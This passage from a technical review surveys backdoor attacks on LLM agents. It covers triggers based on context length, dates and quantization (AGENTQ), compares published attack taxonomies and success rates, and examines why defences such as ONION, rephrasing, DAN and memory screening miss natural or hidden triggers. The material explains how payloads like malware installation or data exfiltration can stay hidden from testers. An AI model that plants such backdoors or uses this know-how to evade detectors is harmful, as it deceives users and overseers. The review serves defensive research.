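| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They counted a leak as correct if the first 30 tokens matched, so the last column doesn't show that the model copied the whole conversation. They also didn't assume that a tool would carry out every call.

A threshold of several hundred tokens would be far too low for a real agent. A single web page can exceed that, so the backdoor would be active almost from the start and ordinary tests would expose it. An attacker would need a threshold that tests rarely reach but real work often does, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens. The experiments don't show whether a model can learn such a high threshold. A harness that summarises old steps could also shorten the context below the threshold and switch the backdoor off.

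The threshold itself is imprecise. In another experiment, a model was supposed to reveal its system prompt once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, and 100% only at 67. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how similarly models represent neighbouring positions. The false trigger rate of a length backdoor therefore depends heavily on how many test inputs fall just short of the threshold.

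To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers changed the position numbers of short inputs without changing the text. The inputs had 30 to 60 tokens, below the threshold of 90. When 40 or 80 was added to every position, the model still gave the attacker's answer 24.2% of the time, which was how often that answer was correct. Doubling the distance between neighbouring tokens raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Padding that the model ignored had no effect. The model was responding to the distance between token positions, which in normal use depends on the length of the text.

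Length can also be one part of a combined trigger. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only if the input began with "cf" and was long enough. At first the model often reacted to "cf" in short inputs too. Adding harmless training examples just below the length threshold fixed this. Qiu and colleagues included interrupted chains in their training data for a similar reason. Both models needed examples of the incomplete condition to learn to respond only to the complete one.

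### Does a length or a date have a location?

Length doesn't fit the idea of a trigger location well. At step `t`, the length of an agent's context is roughly

`L_t = |q| + Σ_{i<t} (|ta_i| + |o_i|)`

where the vertical bars now stand for the number of tokens in the request, in each thought and action, and in each observation. The system prompt and any retrieved memory records add to the total. Every channel contributes. The observation that takes the total past the threshold is only the last contribution, and it would have done nothing in a shorter task.

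Deleting text can distinguish a word trigger from a length trigger. If the trigger is the word "sneakers", removing that word stops the payload and removing an unrelated sentence doesn't. If the trigger is length, removing any sufficiently long piece of text stops the payload. Estimates of how much each token influenced the model's output also differed between trigger types. The influence was concentrated on "cf" when that token was the trigger, but spread over the text around and after the threshold when the trigger was length. Wen and colleagues treat this only as a rough diagnostic, since it doesn't establish a cause.

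A length trigger therefore has an arrival step but no single channel, so its location is most accurately recorded as the whole context. It also has no single author, since either a user who asks many questions or a seller with a very long product page can activate it.

A language model has no clock, so it can react to a date only if it reads or infers the date from something in its context, such as a terminal's output, an email header or a line that the harness puts in the system prompt. A date trigger therefore has a location in the context, though the location can differ from one run to the next. The system prompt falls outside the four channels of request, observation, reasoning and memory, so these channels don't cover everything a model reads.

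A backdoor triggered by a date string behaves differently from one triggered once that date arrives. In the opening example of the Lazarus paper, the agent misbehaves when it sees the string "2027-01-01" in the terminal. In IT Pro, Papailiopoulos describes activation once the clock passes midnight into 2027. An agent with the string as its trigger might misbehave in 2026 after reading a contract that expires on that day, and might never misbehave if nobody used it until 2 January. To activate at any time from 2027 onward, a backdoor would have to recognise any later date too and distinguish today's date from the other dates it reads.

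### A condition outside the text

Some activation conditions lie outside the model's context. Liu and Yan built backdoors that do nothing in the original model but become active after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. People who run models on their own hardware often quantize them first.

The attack, AGENTQ, relies on rounding. Suppose that a quantized model stores every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 as 0.3. An attacker can then move a weight from 0.34 to 0.27 without changing the quantized model. The attack uses this freedom in two stages:

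1. The attacker trains an ordinary backdoor into the model, which gives the weights `θ_h`.
2. The attacker trains the full-precision model to behave normally again, but keeps each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before.

The published weights, `θ*`, satisfy

`Q_m(θ*) = Q_m(θ_h)`

where `Q_m` is quantization in format `m`. Liu and Yan designed the attack for three common formats at once, one with 8 bits and two with 4. The original model behaves normally because of the second stage, and the quantized one is backdoored because the rounding undoes that repair.

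This was harder with agents than with chatbots. When Liu and Yan applied earlier methods directly, the backdoor survived, but the quantized model could no longer write valid tool calls, so the harness would have rejected the payload too. They solved this by planting the backdoor only in roughly the first two thirds of the model's layers and leaving alone the layers that matter most for tool-call format.

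The experiments covered six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three payloads: choosing the wrong tool, adding something to a tool's arguments, and inserting an advertisement. The full-precision models never showed the payload, even when the input contained the trigger. After quantization, the success rate ranged from 76% to 100%, and most results were above 94%. These figures use the most successful of the three formats for each model and task. In practice the victim chooses the format, so the attacker might do worse. In one demonstration, two servers loaded the same 9-billion-parameter model file. The full-precision server behaved normally, and the server that quantized the model to 4 bits showed the payload in every test.

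Even in a quantized model, the input must contain a certain phrase to trigger the backdoor. That phrase can arrive in the user's request or in a tool's output. The payload therefore needs two conditions, but they don't combine like the unrelated cues in the probability example, because quantization is settled before the first step and is the same for every task on a given server. A tester who examines only the full-precision model won't see the payload, even with the right phrase. Testing the quantized copy always meets the first condition, so the tester then needs only the phrase.

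## How published taxonomies classify the same attacks

Three published schemes classify agent backdoors by different properties, so the same attack can have a different label in each. The attack that makes an agent install malware when a request ends with "you know" is an "active" attack in one scheme and a "planning" attack in another. In the third, it is a "thought" attack if the agent then finishes the user's task correctly, and a "query" attack if it does not.

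### Outcome, access and component

Yang and colleagues sort attacks first by whether the final answer changes, and then sort those that change it by trigger location. This gives four combinations but only three names:

| | Trigger in the request | Trigger in an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer changed | Query-Attack | Observation-Attack |
| Final answer unchanged | Thought-Attack | Thought-Attack |

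Readers therefore can't tell from the label "Thought-Attack" where the trigger is. The scheme also has no name for a trigger in the model's own reasoning or in a retrieved memory record.

Wang and colleagues, who created the "you know" attack, call an attack active if the attacker types the trigger and passive if the attacker hides it in the agent's environment. In their notation, the model receives instructions from the standing prompt (`I_prompt`), the user's request (`I_human`) and whatever the environment returns (`I_agent`). An active trigger arrives in `I_human` and a passive one in `I_agent`. Neither label covers a trigger in `I_prompt`, such as today's date, which a harness might state there.

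The two labels combine the attacker's role with the trigger's channel. That works for the attacks Wang and colleagues tested, but not for two others. Customers who ask for "sneakers" set off the Adidas backdoor through their request, without the attacker's help. In the attack on phone agents, the attacker sends the trigger, but it arrives in a screenshot. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) classifies triggers only by channel, as either in the user's instruction or in the environment. Its examples are the word "sneaker" and a specific file in a directory. This classification is easier to apply, but it puts a word customers use every day in the same class as a phrase only the attacker knows.

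*BackdoorAgent* sorts attacks by the stage of the agent's work that they compromise: planning, memory or tools. At step `t`, planning produces a plan `p_t`, memory returns a retrieved record `m_t`, and tools return an observation `o_t`. The harness adds all three to the context `x_t`:

`x_{t+1} = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}`

The symbol `∪` means that the new material joins what is already there. An attack with trigger `τ` replaces one of the three components, `P`, `M` or `T`, and leaves the other two alone:

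`A_τ = (P_τ, M, T)` or `(P, M_τ, T)` or `(P, M, T_τ)`

Because the user's request is not one of the parts that can change, an attack with its trigger in the request has to go under one of the three stages. The paper puts both BadChain and Wang and colleagues' BadAgent attacks under planning.

### Eight attacks in three schemes

*BackdoorAgent* also includes the attack from *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which hid text in web pages to change what an agent bought, for example NVIDIA shares instead of Microsoft shares.

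The table classifies eight attacks under the three schemes and by the four coordinates introduced earlier: the trigger's channel, the step where the trigger arrives, the step where the payload begins, and the effect on the final answer. *BackdoorAgent* itself classifies BadAgent, BadChain, AgentPoison and AdvAgent. The other entries in its column are based on its definitions and cover attacks it didn't test.

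| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *BackdoorAgent* | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adidas agent, "sneakers" in the request | Query | Neither | Planning | request, 0, 1, changed |
| Adidas agent, product in the search results | Observation | Passive | Planning or tools | observation, 1, 2, changed |
| Translation agent | Thought | Neither | Planning | request, 0, 1, unchanged |
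| BadAgent, "you know" | Thought or query | Active | Planning | request, 0, 1, usually unchanged |
| BadChain | Query | Active | Planning | request, 0, 1, changed |
| AgentPoison | Query | Active if the attacker types the phrase | Memory | request, 0, 1, changed |
| Chain-of-Trigger | Query, then observation | Active, then passive | Planning or tools | request and observations; 0, 1 and 2; 1; changed |
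| AdvAgent | Observation | Passive | Tools | observation, `i`, `i + 1`, changed |

The "you know" attack has two possible labels in the second column, even with the same trigger and payload, because that scheme classifies attacks by outcome. If the agent installs the malware and then returns to the user's task, its answer is unchanged, but Wang and colleagues write that an agent under an active attack may also abandon the task.

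Chain-of-Trigger doesn't fit into just one class in any of the schemes, because Qiu and colleagues put one trigger in the request and the others in the shop's pages. Its entries list the triggers separately, each with the step at which it arrives.

### Why BadChain counts as a planning attack

Xiang and colleagues put BadChain's trigger in the user's question and its rule in worked examples in the prompt. They tested it on reasoning problems, not on agents. *BackdoorAgent* calls it a planning attack, presumably because it changes the model's reasoning. Planning would then be the attack's target, not the location of its trigger or rule.

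BadAgent and BadChain have the same label, but they need different fixes, and an agent's owner can't determine from the label which one to use. BadChain relies on altered examples in the prompt, which the owner can remove while keeping the model. BadAgent's rule is in the model's weights, so the owner has to repair or replace the model.

The four coordinates have a similar gap. The table gives the "sneakers" agent, BadChain and AgentPoison identical coordinates, although a different component holds the rule in each. A fifth coordinate for that component would separate them. *BackdoorAgent* captures part of this information with its memory class, which the other two schemes lack.

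*BackdoorAgent* gives all of BadAgent one entry, under planning, although two of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues tested were passive. An appendix to *BackdoorAgent* defines tool attacks as those whose triggers appear in tool outputs or observations of the environment. That definition fits both passive attacks, whose triggers were an invisible button and a planted product. The Adidas product in the search results is similarly hard to classify, because the attacker altered the model but the trigger arrives through a tool.

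Attacks that use several components are even harder to classify. Zhang and Pei trained a model that reads the user's data with its memory tool and sends them out in a search request. Someone who traced the data would probably classify this as a memory or tool attack, although the altered component is the model. The search tool is also part of the attack, because the attacker runs the server that answers the search.

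### An injection among the backdoors

AdvAgent isn't a backdoor under the usual definition, because Xu and colleagues had no access to the agent's weights or software. They trained a separate model to write misleading text, which they hid in parts of a web page that the user doesn't see. SeeAct, a web agent running on GPT-4V, carried out the attacker's action in 97.5% of cases across 440 tasks. The attacker could then switch the target to another company without repeating the optimisation.

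The attack left SeeAct's model unaltered, so it meets the earlier test for indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues also call their hidden texts prompt injections. They describe the earlier studies by Yang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues as backdoor attacks, which required training the model.

*BackdoorAgent* includes AdvAgent because of how it defines a successful backdoor:

`A(q) → benign behaviour`

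`A_τ(q) → backdoor behaviour`

`A(q)` is a clean run on the request `q`, and `A_τ(q)` is a run in which the attacker has inserted the trigger into one component's output. The definition compares only these two runs, so any successful prompt injection satisfies it. A definition that required a planted rule would need a third run, in which the attacker has altered the agent but not inserted the trigger. An agent with a backdoor would behave normally in that run.

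### Seven attacks on ten models

The researchers behind *BackdoorAgent* used the scheme to compare attacks in one experimental framework. They built four applications, each with its own payload:

- **Question answering:** a wrong or controlled answer.
- **Coding:** a destructive operation, such as deleting a database.
- **Web navigation:** a wrong action, such as buying the wrong item.
- **Driving:** an unsafe action, such as a sudden stop.

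They tested question answering, coding and driving on five closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and on five open ones, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. Web navigation requires a model that can read images, so they tested it separately on four models.

The planning attacks were BadChain and BadAgent. The memory attacks were AgentPoison, PoisonedRAG and TrojanRAG; the last two target agents that look up documents before answering. The tool attacks were AdvAgent and DemonAgent, which uses encrypted backdoors.

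The paper reports these average success rates by stage:

| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

Memory attacks had the highest average in every model family except DeepSeek, where tool attacks did slightly better. The researchers attribute the strength of memory attacks to the harness repeatedly adding the poisoned text to the context. Memory attacks also used the most tokens as the trigger grew stronger.

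### Persistence or success?

The paper's abstract presents the three GPT averages as the share of attacks in which the trigger persisted. Its results table lists them as attack success rates, which appears to be correct. For example, BadChain's six success rates on the two GPT models average 43.58%.

Persistence and success are different things. A trigger can stay in the context for ten steps without causing the payload, and an attack can succeed at the first step and leave nothing behind. The paper itself rates AdvAgent's persistence as "short-term" and that of the three memory attacks as "long-term". On the GPT models, AdvAgent nevertheless had a higher success rate than any of them:

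| Attack | Stage | Average success on the two GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| BadChain | Planning | 43.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | Memory | 81.4% |
| TrojanRAG | Memory | 74.1% |
| AgentPoison | Memory | 78.4% |
| AdvAgent | Tools | 87.7% |
| DemonAgent | Tools | 32.9% |

The researchers recorded every step of each run, so they could have measured how long each trigger stayed in the context and whether it affected later steps. The published averages don't show either.

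### What the averages leave out

The stage averages also depend heavily on which attacks are included. Tools would have been the most vulnerable stage of the GPT models if only AdvAgent had been tested there, and the least vulnerable if only DemonAgent had been. The planning average for the GPT, Claude and Gemini families includes only BadChain, because the paper reports no BadAgent results on closed models. The three memory attacks had more similar success rates on the GPT models, which is some evidence that they belong in the same category.

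The averages also cover only question answering, coding and driving, although the table's title refers to all tasks. Leaving out web navigation matters most for Claude, because BadChain succeeded against it 97.4% of the time there and no other attack succeeded at all. If web navigation counted equally with the other three, Claude's averages would be 32.2% for planning, 41.1% for memory and 17.3% for tools. The gap between memory and planning would shrink from 44 percentage points to 9.

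DeepSeek is the exception because of a single result. AdvAgent succeeded in 86.5% of coding cases on DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 7.9% on DeepSeek-R1. If both models had scored 7.9%, DeepSeek's tool average would have been 35.7%, below its memory average of 38.9%. Qwen is not a clear example of the general pattern either, since its memory and tool averages differ by one percentage point. Gemini's published memory average of 75.39% is about four points higher than the individual results imply.

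The researchers conclude that vulnerability depends more on the channel of an attack than on the task, but their own BadChain results are strong evidence against this as a general rule. Across the five open models, BadChain succeeded in 12% to 22% of question-answering and coding cases, but in 92% to 98% of driving cases. The attack and the models were the same, so the application must account for most of the difference. The researchers plausibly attribute it to accumulating errors, since each bad driving action changes the situation in which the agent chooses its next one.

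The preprint also departs from its own classification when it discusses the channels. It cites BadChain's high driving scores as evidence about tools and an AdvAgent result as evidence about memory.

### Contaminated inputs and backdoored weights

Neither the January 2026 preprint of *BackdoorAgent* nor the version published at ACL 2026 describes retraining the models. The results on closed models therefore concern contaminated prompts, records and tool outputs, and are weak evidence about how easily someone could plant a backdoor in the weights of Claude or GPT-5 mini.

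Whether the *BackdoorAgent* researchers retrained the models matters more for BadAgent than for BadChain and AgentPoison, which never relied on changing the model's weights. BadAgent succeeded only 7% to 27% of the time in the tests on open models, compared with at least 85% in the original experiments. If the researchers didn't retrain the models, the low rates are expected, because an ordinary model has never learned to treat "you know" as a command. But they may have fine-tuned the open models and left this out of the paper, which would explain why BadAgent is missing from the closed-model results.

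The experiment also doesn't measure whether the attacks are conditional. The clean accuracy scores come from unattacked agents, and the scores under attack come from runs with the trigger. The attacked agent was never run without the trigger, so the false trigger rate can't be calculated. An attack that made the agent misbehave all the time could score as well as a backdoor that activates only on its trigger.

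Some of the accuracy scores are hard to reconcile with the success rates. On GPT-4o mini, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 91.3% of question-answering cases, and the agent's accuracy under attack was 56.3%. The paper reports that both measures come from the same triggered runs, so at least 47.6% of the runs must count as both successful attacks and correct answers. That is impossible if the payload is a wrong answer. The paper also lists a "controlled response" as an objective, which could leave the answer correct, but it doesn't report how many cases had this objective. Its claim that successful attacks leave task accuracy largely intact is therefore uncertain, at least for question answering.

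The ACL version reports the same averages by stage. It drops an appendix on how the researchers built each class of attack, which is the main change relevant to classification. That appendix described the triggers of planning attacks as being in the agent's planning trace, although BadChain's trigger is in the question.

Memory attacks had a higher average than planning attacks in all five families, and adding the web results doesn't reverse this. These models seem to have often acted on text planted in the material they retrieved, more often than they followed BadChain. The experiment includes too few attacks to show that memory is generally a weaker point than planning or tools.

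### Choosing a scheme

Yang and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for deciding what a test should examine. If an attack changes the final answer, a tester may find it by checking the purchase or the solution. A Thought-Attack leaves the final answer unchanged, so the tester also needs to check the tool calls. The tester still has to record the trigger's channel separately, because the Thought-Attack label doesn't include it.

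The distinction between active and passive attacks is more helpful for deciding whose access to restrict. Limiting who can send requests to a server agent would block most attackers who need to type "you know". It would do little against a trigger in a product listing, since any seller may be able to publish one. Anyone using the scheme needs to add a third class for triggers that ordinary users supply by accident, such as "sneakers". Restricting access doesn't help there, because the customers the agent is meant to serve set off the backdoor.

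Classifying attacks by component is most useful for repairs, provided that each class corresponds to the component that contains the planted rule. *BackdoorAgent*'s memory class does this for AgentPoison, where the owner can look for planted records. The taxonomy's planning class would have to be split into prompt and weights to do the same. AdvAgent needs a separate class because the agent contains no planted rule and the text to remove is on somebody else's web page.

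## Input filters and anomaly detectors at each trigger location

Most of the defences researchers first tried on backdoored agents come from work on text classifiers and single-turn language models, which have only one input and one output to inspect. In an agent, such a defence can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor affects the channels and steps it inspects.

| Defence | What it inspects | What can escape it |
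|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Usually the user's request | Triggers in observations, reasoning and memory, and ordinary words in the request |
| Rephrasing | Usually the user's request | Triggers in the other channels, and topics the user really means |
| Distance score | The model's internal state as it writes | Payloads that barely change a long thought |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write each token | Rules in the prompt or memory, if the reference model reads them too |
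| Memory screening | Records, when the agent saves or retrieves them | Triggers in other channels, and false claims in plain language |

### Removing improbable words

ONION is a word filter that looks for words that don't fit the sentence around them. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model:

`p = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(w_k | w_<k) )`

Here `n` is the number of words, and `P(w_k | w_<k)` is the probability of word `k` given the words before it. As *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains, ONION first computes the perplexity `p_0` of the whole sentence, usually with the small model GPT-2. It then removes each word in turn, computes the new perplexity `p_i`, and gives the word a suspicion score:

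`f_i = p_0 − p_i`

Suppose "buy black sneakers cf" has a perplexity of 400, and "buy black sneakers" has a perplexity of 80. The score of "cf" is then 320, and the filter deletes it. Removing "sneakers" instead would leave a stranger sentence, so that word's score would be low or negative.

ONION fails when the trigger reads naturally. *RAP* (2021), a paper on a competing defence, points out that inserting a natural sentence hardly changes the input's perplexity. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on a film-review classifier in which ONION accepted 17% of poisoned inputs as clean when the trigger was a rare word, and all of them when it was a sentence.

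Triggers for agents are often even more ordinary. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* tested ONION's suspicion scores on requests with triggers such as ".txt" for an operating-system agent and "update" for a database agent. On average, about 21 other words in the request scored higher than the trigger, whereas the rare string "cf" always had the highest score. A filter strict enough to delete "update" would therefore also delete much of the request.

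A larger model used as the filter has a similar limit. In *AutoBackdoor*'s tests, GPT-4 detected nearly 100% of the prompts with a simple inserted trigger, but only 40% to 70% of those from two stealthier attacks. The paper attributes the detections to odd words, awkward insertions and inconsistencies in meaning, none of which appear when the trigger is a customer's request for sneakers.

### Rephrasing the request

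A defender can rephrase every request in the hope of removing a trigger without having to identify it. One method is back-translation, which translates the request into another language and back. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025), a study of backdoors in phone agents, used a separate language model to do this with German. This depends on the translation dropping trigger words that are irrelevant to the sentence's meaning.

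That assumption is reasonable for "cf", and perhaps for "you know", which is common enough to pass a word filter but adds nothing to a request for a file count. It doesn't hold for "sneakers", because the agent would order the wrong product if translation dropped the word. Replacing it with a synonym might not help either, since some requests for shoes also activated the Adidas agent's backdoor.

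*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* proposes ReAgent, which checks an agent's behaviour for inconsistencies, and compares it with baselines that include rephrasing and SelfCheckGPT. In rephrasing, the agent itself rewrites each request before carrying it out. SelfCheckGPT has the agent generate several responses and checks whether they agree. The table gives the range across GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, all from before 2025. For each trigger, the researchers built one backdoor that affected both thoughts and actions, and one that affected only actions.

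| Trigger in the request | Where the payload appears | Attack success with rephrasing | Attack success with SelfCheckGPT | False alarms with SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ".txt" | Thought and action | 46–58% | 52–67% | 18–31% |
| ".txt" | Action only | 80–90% | 78–84% | 12–30% |
| "update" | Thought and action | 97–99% | 89–94% | 21–32% |
| "update" | Action only | 97–99% | 88–94% | 7–14% |
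| "sneaker" | Thought and action | 84–97% | 88–94% | 16–22% |
| "sneaker" | Action only | 89–98% | 82–90% | 17–26% |

According to the paper, rephrasing fails because a trigger that expresses the user's intention can't be removed without changing the instruction. This fits "update" and "sneaker" well, but the lower rates for ".txt" are harder to interpret. A rewritten request might say "text file" instead, but that should have helped equally against both backdoors with this trigger. The main comparison doesn't give success rates without a defence, so the backdoor with lower rates may have been weaker from the start.

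SelfCheckGPT can miss a backdoor that works nearly every time, because several responses to the same triggered request will all contain the payload and agree with one another. Disagreement is also common in harmless tasks, where an agent can often reach the same goal in several ways, which may explain the false alarms. SelfCheckGPT did better in a later test on GPT-4o with the operating-system agent. The attack succeeded 23% of the time under SelfCheckGPT, with 7% false alarms, and 61% of the time under rephrasing.

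Rephrasing has a false positive rate of 0% throughout, which means that clean requests didn't set off the payload. The rate doesn't measure how often rewriting changed a file name, a price limit or some other detail the user cared about.

### Filters on observations and reasoning

All of these tests put the trigger in the request. If the trigger is an Adidas product in the search results, a filter on the request receives only an order for black sneakers, which contains no trigger to remove. The defender would also have to run the filter on every tool output before the agent reads it.

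Filtering observations would be much harder than filtering requests. Web pages, file listings and error messages are full of product codes, paths and identifiers that the agent often needs for its task. A word filter would flag many of them because they are improbable as ordinary text, and rephrasing could damage a link or a command that the agent needs to copy exactly. Both defenses would probably leave in place the Adidas product used as a trigger, since it is a normal search result and the agent needs to know the brand.

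A filter on tool outputs could still catch a random-looking trigger, although in the customer-service experiment such a trigger was much harder to plant than a natural-language notice. A word filter cannot detect a phone notification's icon, because the agent sees the icon as part of an image.

Filters also need to check the model's own text for triggers. Zhang and colleagues found that ONION, back-translation and a third input-side defence all missed a trigger in the model's earlier reply.

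### Measuring distance from normal thoughts

DAN, the detector that Yang and colleagues ran on their shopping agents, inspects the model's internal state instead of its input text. In principle, it can work wherever the trigger appears, because a trigger has to affect the internal state to change what the model does. The defender needs access to that state, which rules out most models available only through an online service.

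Chen and colleagues designed DAN for classifiers. The defender runs a set of clean examples through the model and records the internal state after each layer. For layer `i`, this gives a centre `c_ij` for each class `j`, and a matrix `Σ_i` that describes how the clean states vary around their centres. For a new input `x` with internal state `f_i(x)`, the distance is

`M_i(x) = min_j (f_i(x) − c_ij)^T Σ_i^(−1) (f_i(x) − c_ij)`

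This is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class (strictly, its square). It counts a deviation as larger if clean examples rarely vary in that direction. The layer that best reveals a backdoor differs between attacks, so DAN puts all layers on a common scale and takes the largest value:

`S(x) = max_i (M_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i`

Here `μ_i` and `σ_i` are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for other clean examples. An input with a high `S(x)` is suspicious.

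DAN worked very well on classifiers. With a threshold meant to reject 5% of clean inputs, it accepted an average of 0.51% of poisoned inputs in a film-review test with short texts and 3.12% in another with longer reviews.

Yang and colleagues adapted the method to agents by measuring either the state at the last token of a thought or the average state over all its tokens. They tested it against both shopping backdoors with 50 poisoned traces, both when the defender knew which round contained the trigger and when the defender did not. They call it impractical to assume that a defender knows the round.

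AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned case has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned cases that the detector classifies as clean when its threshold is set to reject 5% of clean validation examples.

| Trigger | Round of the trigger | AUROC | Poisoned cases accepted as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Unknown | 74% | 95–96% |
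| Request | Known | 81–82% | 83–91% |
| Observation | Unknown | 62–65% | 100% |
| Observation | Known | 68–69% | 100% |

A detector that flagged 5% of cases at random would accept 95% of the poisoned ones. When the round was unknown, DAN did no better than this against the query trigger and slightly worse against the observation trigger, where it caught none of the poisoned cases.

An AUROC of 82% can occur with such a high false acceptance rate because AUROC takes every threshold into account, while the false acceptance rate uses only one strict threshold. If clean and poisoned scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 82% would correspond to a false acceptance rate of about 64%. The reported rates are considerably higher, possibly because some harmless thoughts also lie very far from the clean examples, which pushes the threshold beyond most poisoned thoughts.

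That would fit the researchers' explanation, which is the length and variety of an agent's thoughts. A film-review classifier sorts its inputs into two classes and its internal states cluster accordingly, but an agent's thoughts about shopping don't fall into a few classes. The lower AUROC for observation triggers suggests that the trigger's location also matters, though the two backdoors' different payloads may explain part of the gap.

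The experiment didn't include the translation agent. Yang and colleagues expect attacks of that kind to be even harder to detect because they leave the final answer unchanged.

### False alarms over a long task

A defender who doesn't know when the trigger will arrive has to check every step, which multiplies the chances of a false alarm. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean steps, and that a task takes 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

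`1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 1 − 0.358 ≈ 0.64`

About 64% of clean tasks would therefore contain a flagged step.

Triggered tasks are probably rare, which makes each alarm even less informative. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tasks contain a trigger and the detector catches all ten. It also flags about 6,400 of the 9,990 clean tasks, so only about one in 640 flagged tasks is a real attack. If the agent stopped at every alarm, it would leave most of its tasks unfinished.

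To flag only 5% of clean 20-step tasks, a defender would have to set the detector to flag no more than about 0.26% of clean steps. DAN already missed at least four fifths of the poisoned cases at a threshold of 5%, so it would catch almost none at a stricter one.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. An unusual but harmless task might produce several while ordinary tasks produce none, so the share of clean tasks flagged would be lower than 64%. If every false alarm fell in the same 5% of tasks, that share would be 5%. Developers can find the real share only by testing whole tasks, because the false alarm rate for single steps doesn't determine it.

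### Comparing token probabilities

Some defences for single-turn models look for tokens that a backdoored model writes with unusual confidence. CleanGen, one such method, compares the probability of each token under the suspect model and a reference model:

`r = P_suspect(token | context) / P_reference(token | context)`

A large ratio means that the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, as it might if it had learned to write "Adidas" after a trigger.

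*BackdoorAgent* applies this kind of analysis to agent runs with and without a trigger. On average, the tokens the attacker wanted were only slightly more probable than other tokens, even when the attack controlled the agent's behaviour, and the difference varied between tasks. The AUROC across all tasks and attacks was only modestly better than guessing. The researchers suggest that harmful effects in an agent can appear late and mix with normal reasoning, retrieved records and tool outputs, which weakens the signal.

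A simpler explanation for part of this result may be that the ratio can reveal only a preference that the suspect model has and the reference model lacks. Most attacks in *BackdoorAgent* used contaminated prompts, records or tool outputs, and a reference model that read the same planted text might favour the same tokens. Pooling all attacks also hides whether they were easier to detect at one trigger location than at another.

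### Screening memory records

A defender can inspect memory records when the agent saves them, to keep bad ones out. Inspecting them again when the harness retrieves them also covers records that were already in memory.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a four-stage screen on new records in Aegis, a memory system that he helps build. The screen caught 83% of the indirect prompt injections in his tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless texts that contained words typical of injections. But it let through all 360 records that stated a plain falsehood, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account. These records made up 1.2% of the memory but reduced the agent's accuracy on a test of long-term memory from 85% to 30%.

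The false records contained no trigger, so they are misinformation rather than a backdoor. The result still matters for attacks such as MINJA, because a screen can't detect the false link between two patients without checking it against another source. Karunanidhi argues that this limit applies to any screen that looks only at the text.

Tests on more obvious poison can overstate how well a filter works. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini caught every poisoned record in a test, but those records contained explicit commands. The paper predicts that harmless-sounding paraphrases could fool such a screen. It proposes an anomaly detector that compares records by their embeddings and takes less than a thousandth of a second per record, compared with about 1.2 seconds for GPT-4o-mini.

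*MEMSAD* also tested Mem0, a memory system that rewrites records before saving them. The rewriting removed the structure of AgentPoison's optimised trigger and reduced the attack's retrieval success to zero. Rephrasing a request works for the same reason, and an attacker can exploit the same weakness in both defences by disguising the trigger as a name.

Screening at retrieval can take context into account. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes two such filters. In the first, a language model removes manipulative or incoherent material from the retrieved records. The second, A-MemGuard, infers the reasoning each record would lead to and discards records whose reasoning differs from the consensus. This consensus check should help when one retrieved record in five is poisoned. But AgentPoison is designed so that every retrieved record is poisoned, so the poisoned records may form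 the consensus.

Other filters score records by trust. In Sunil and colleagues' system, the agent saves a new record only if its trust score is high enough. The score then declines with age, and the harness ignores records that fall below a threshold. This could filter out old poisoned records, but also old genuine ones, which protected the health-record agent in the same researchers' attack tests.

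Karunanidhi measured the harm this kind of ranking can do. His system gives records from untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool outputs, a lower rank. At the default setting, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no defence. A stronger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory where most untrusted records were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted channels, the system retrieved no relevant records for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

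False alarms can also add up in memory, even at a low rate. If a screen has an independent 1.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each record, an agent that tries to save 20 records has a 26% chance of losing at least one. Karunanidhi measured the 1.5% rate on texts chosen to cause false alarms, so the rate for ordinary text may be lower. But a lost record may go unnoticed until the agent needs it.

### A trigger with no suspicious words

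A backdoor triggered by context length has no trigger text for a content filter to find. Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences against their length backdoor, which activated at 90 tokens.

With inputs of 100 tokens, ONION reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 90.5% and 98.9%, depending on how many words it removed. This small effect was accidental, since at the most aggressive setting ONION shortened the inputs to an average of 89.9 tokens, which put some of them below the threshold. A defender who relied on this would damage ordinary requests for a small and unreliable benefit.

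BAIT searches the model for an output with an unusually strong link to some hidden condition, without having to find the condition itself. It flagged none of the models, backdoored or clean. On the backdoored models, it either stopped without finding a meaningful output or produced a string unrelated to the payload.

STRIP seemed to work at first. It mixes each input with various harmless texts and measures how much the first token of the output varies, using entropy:

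`H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)`

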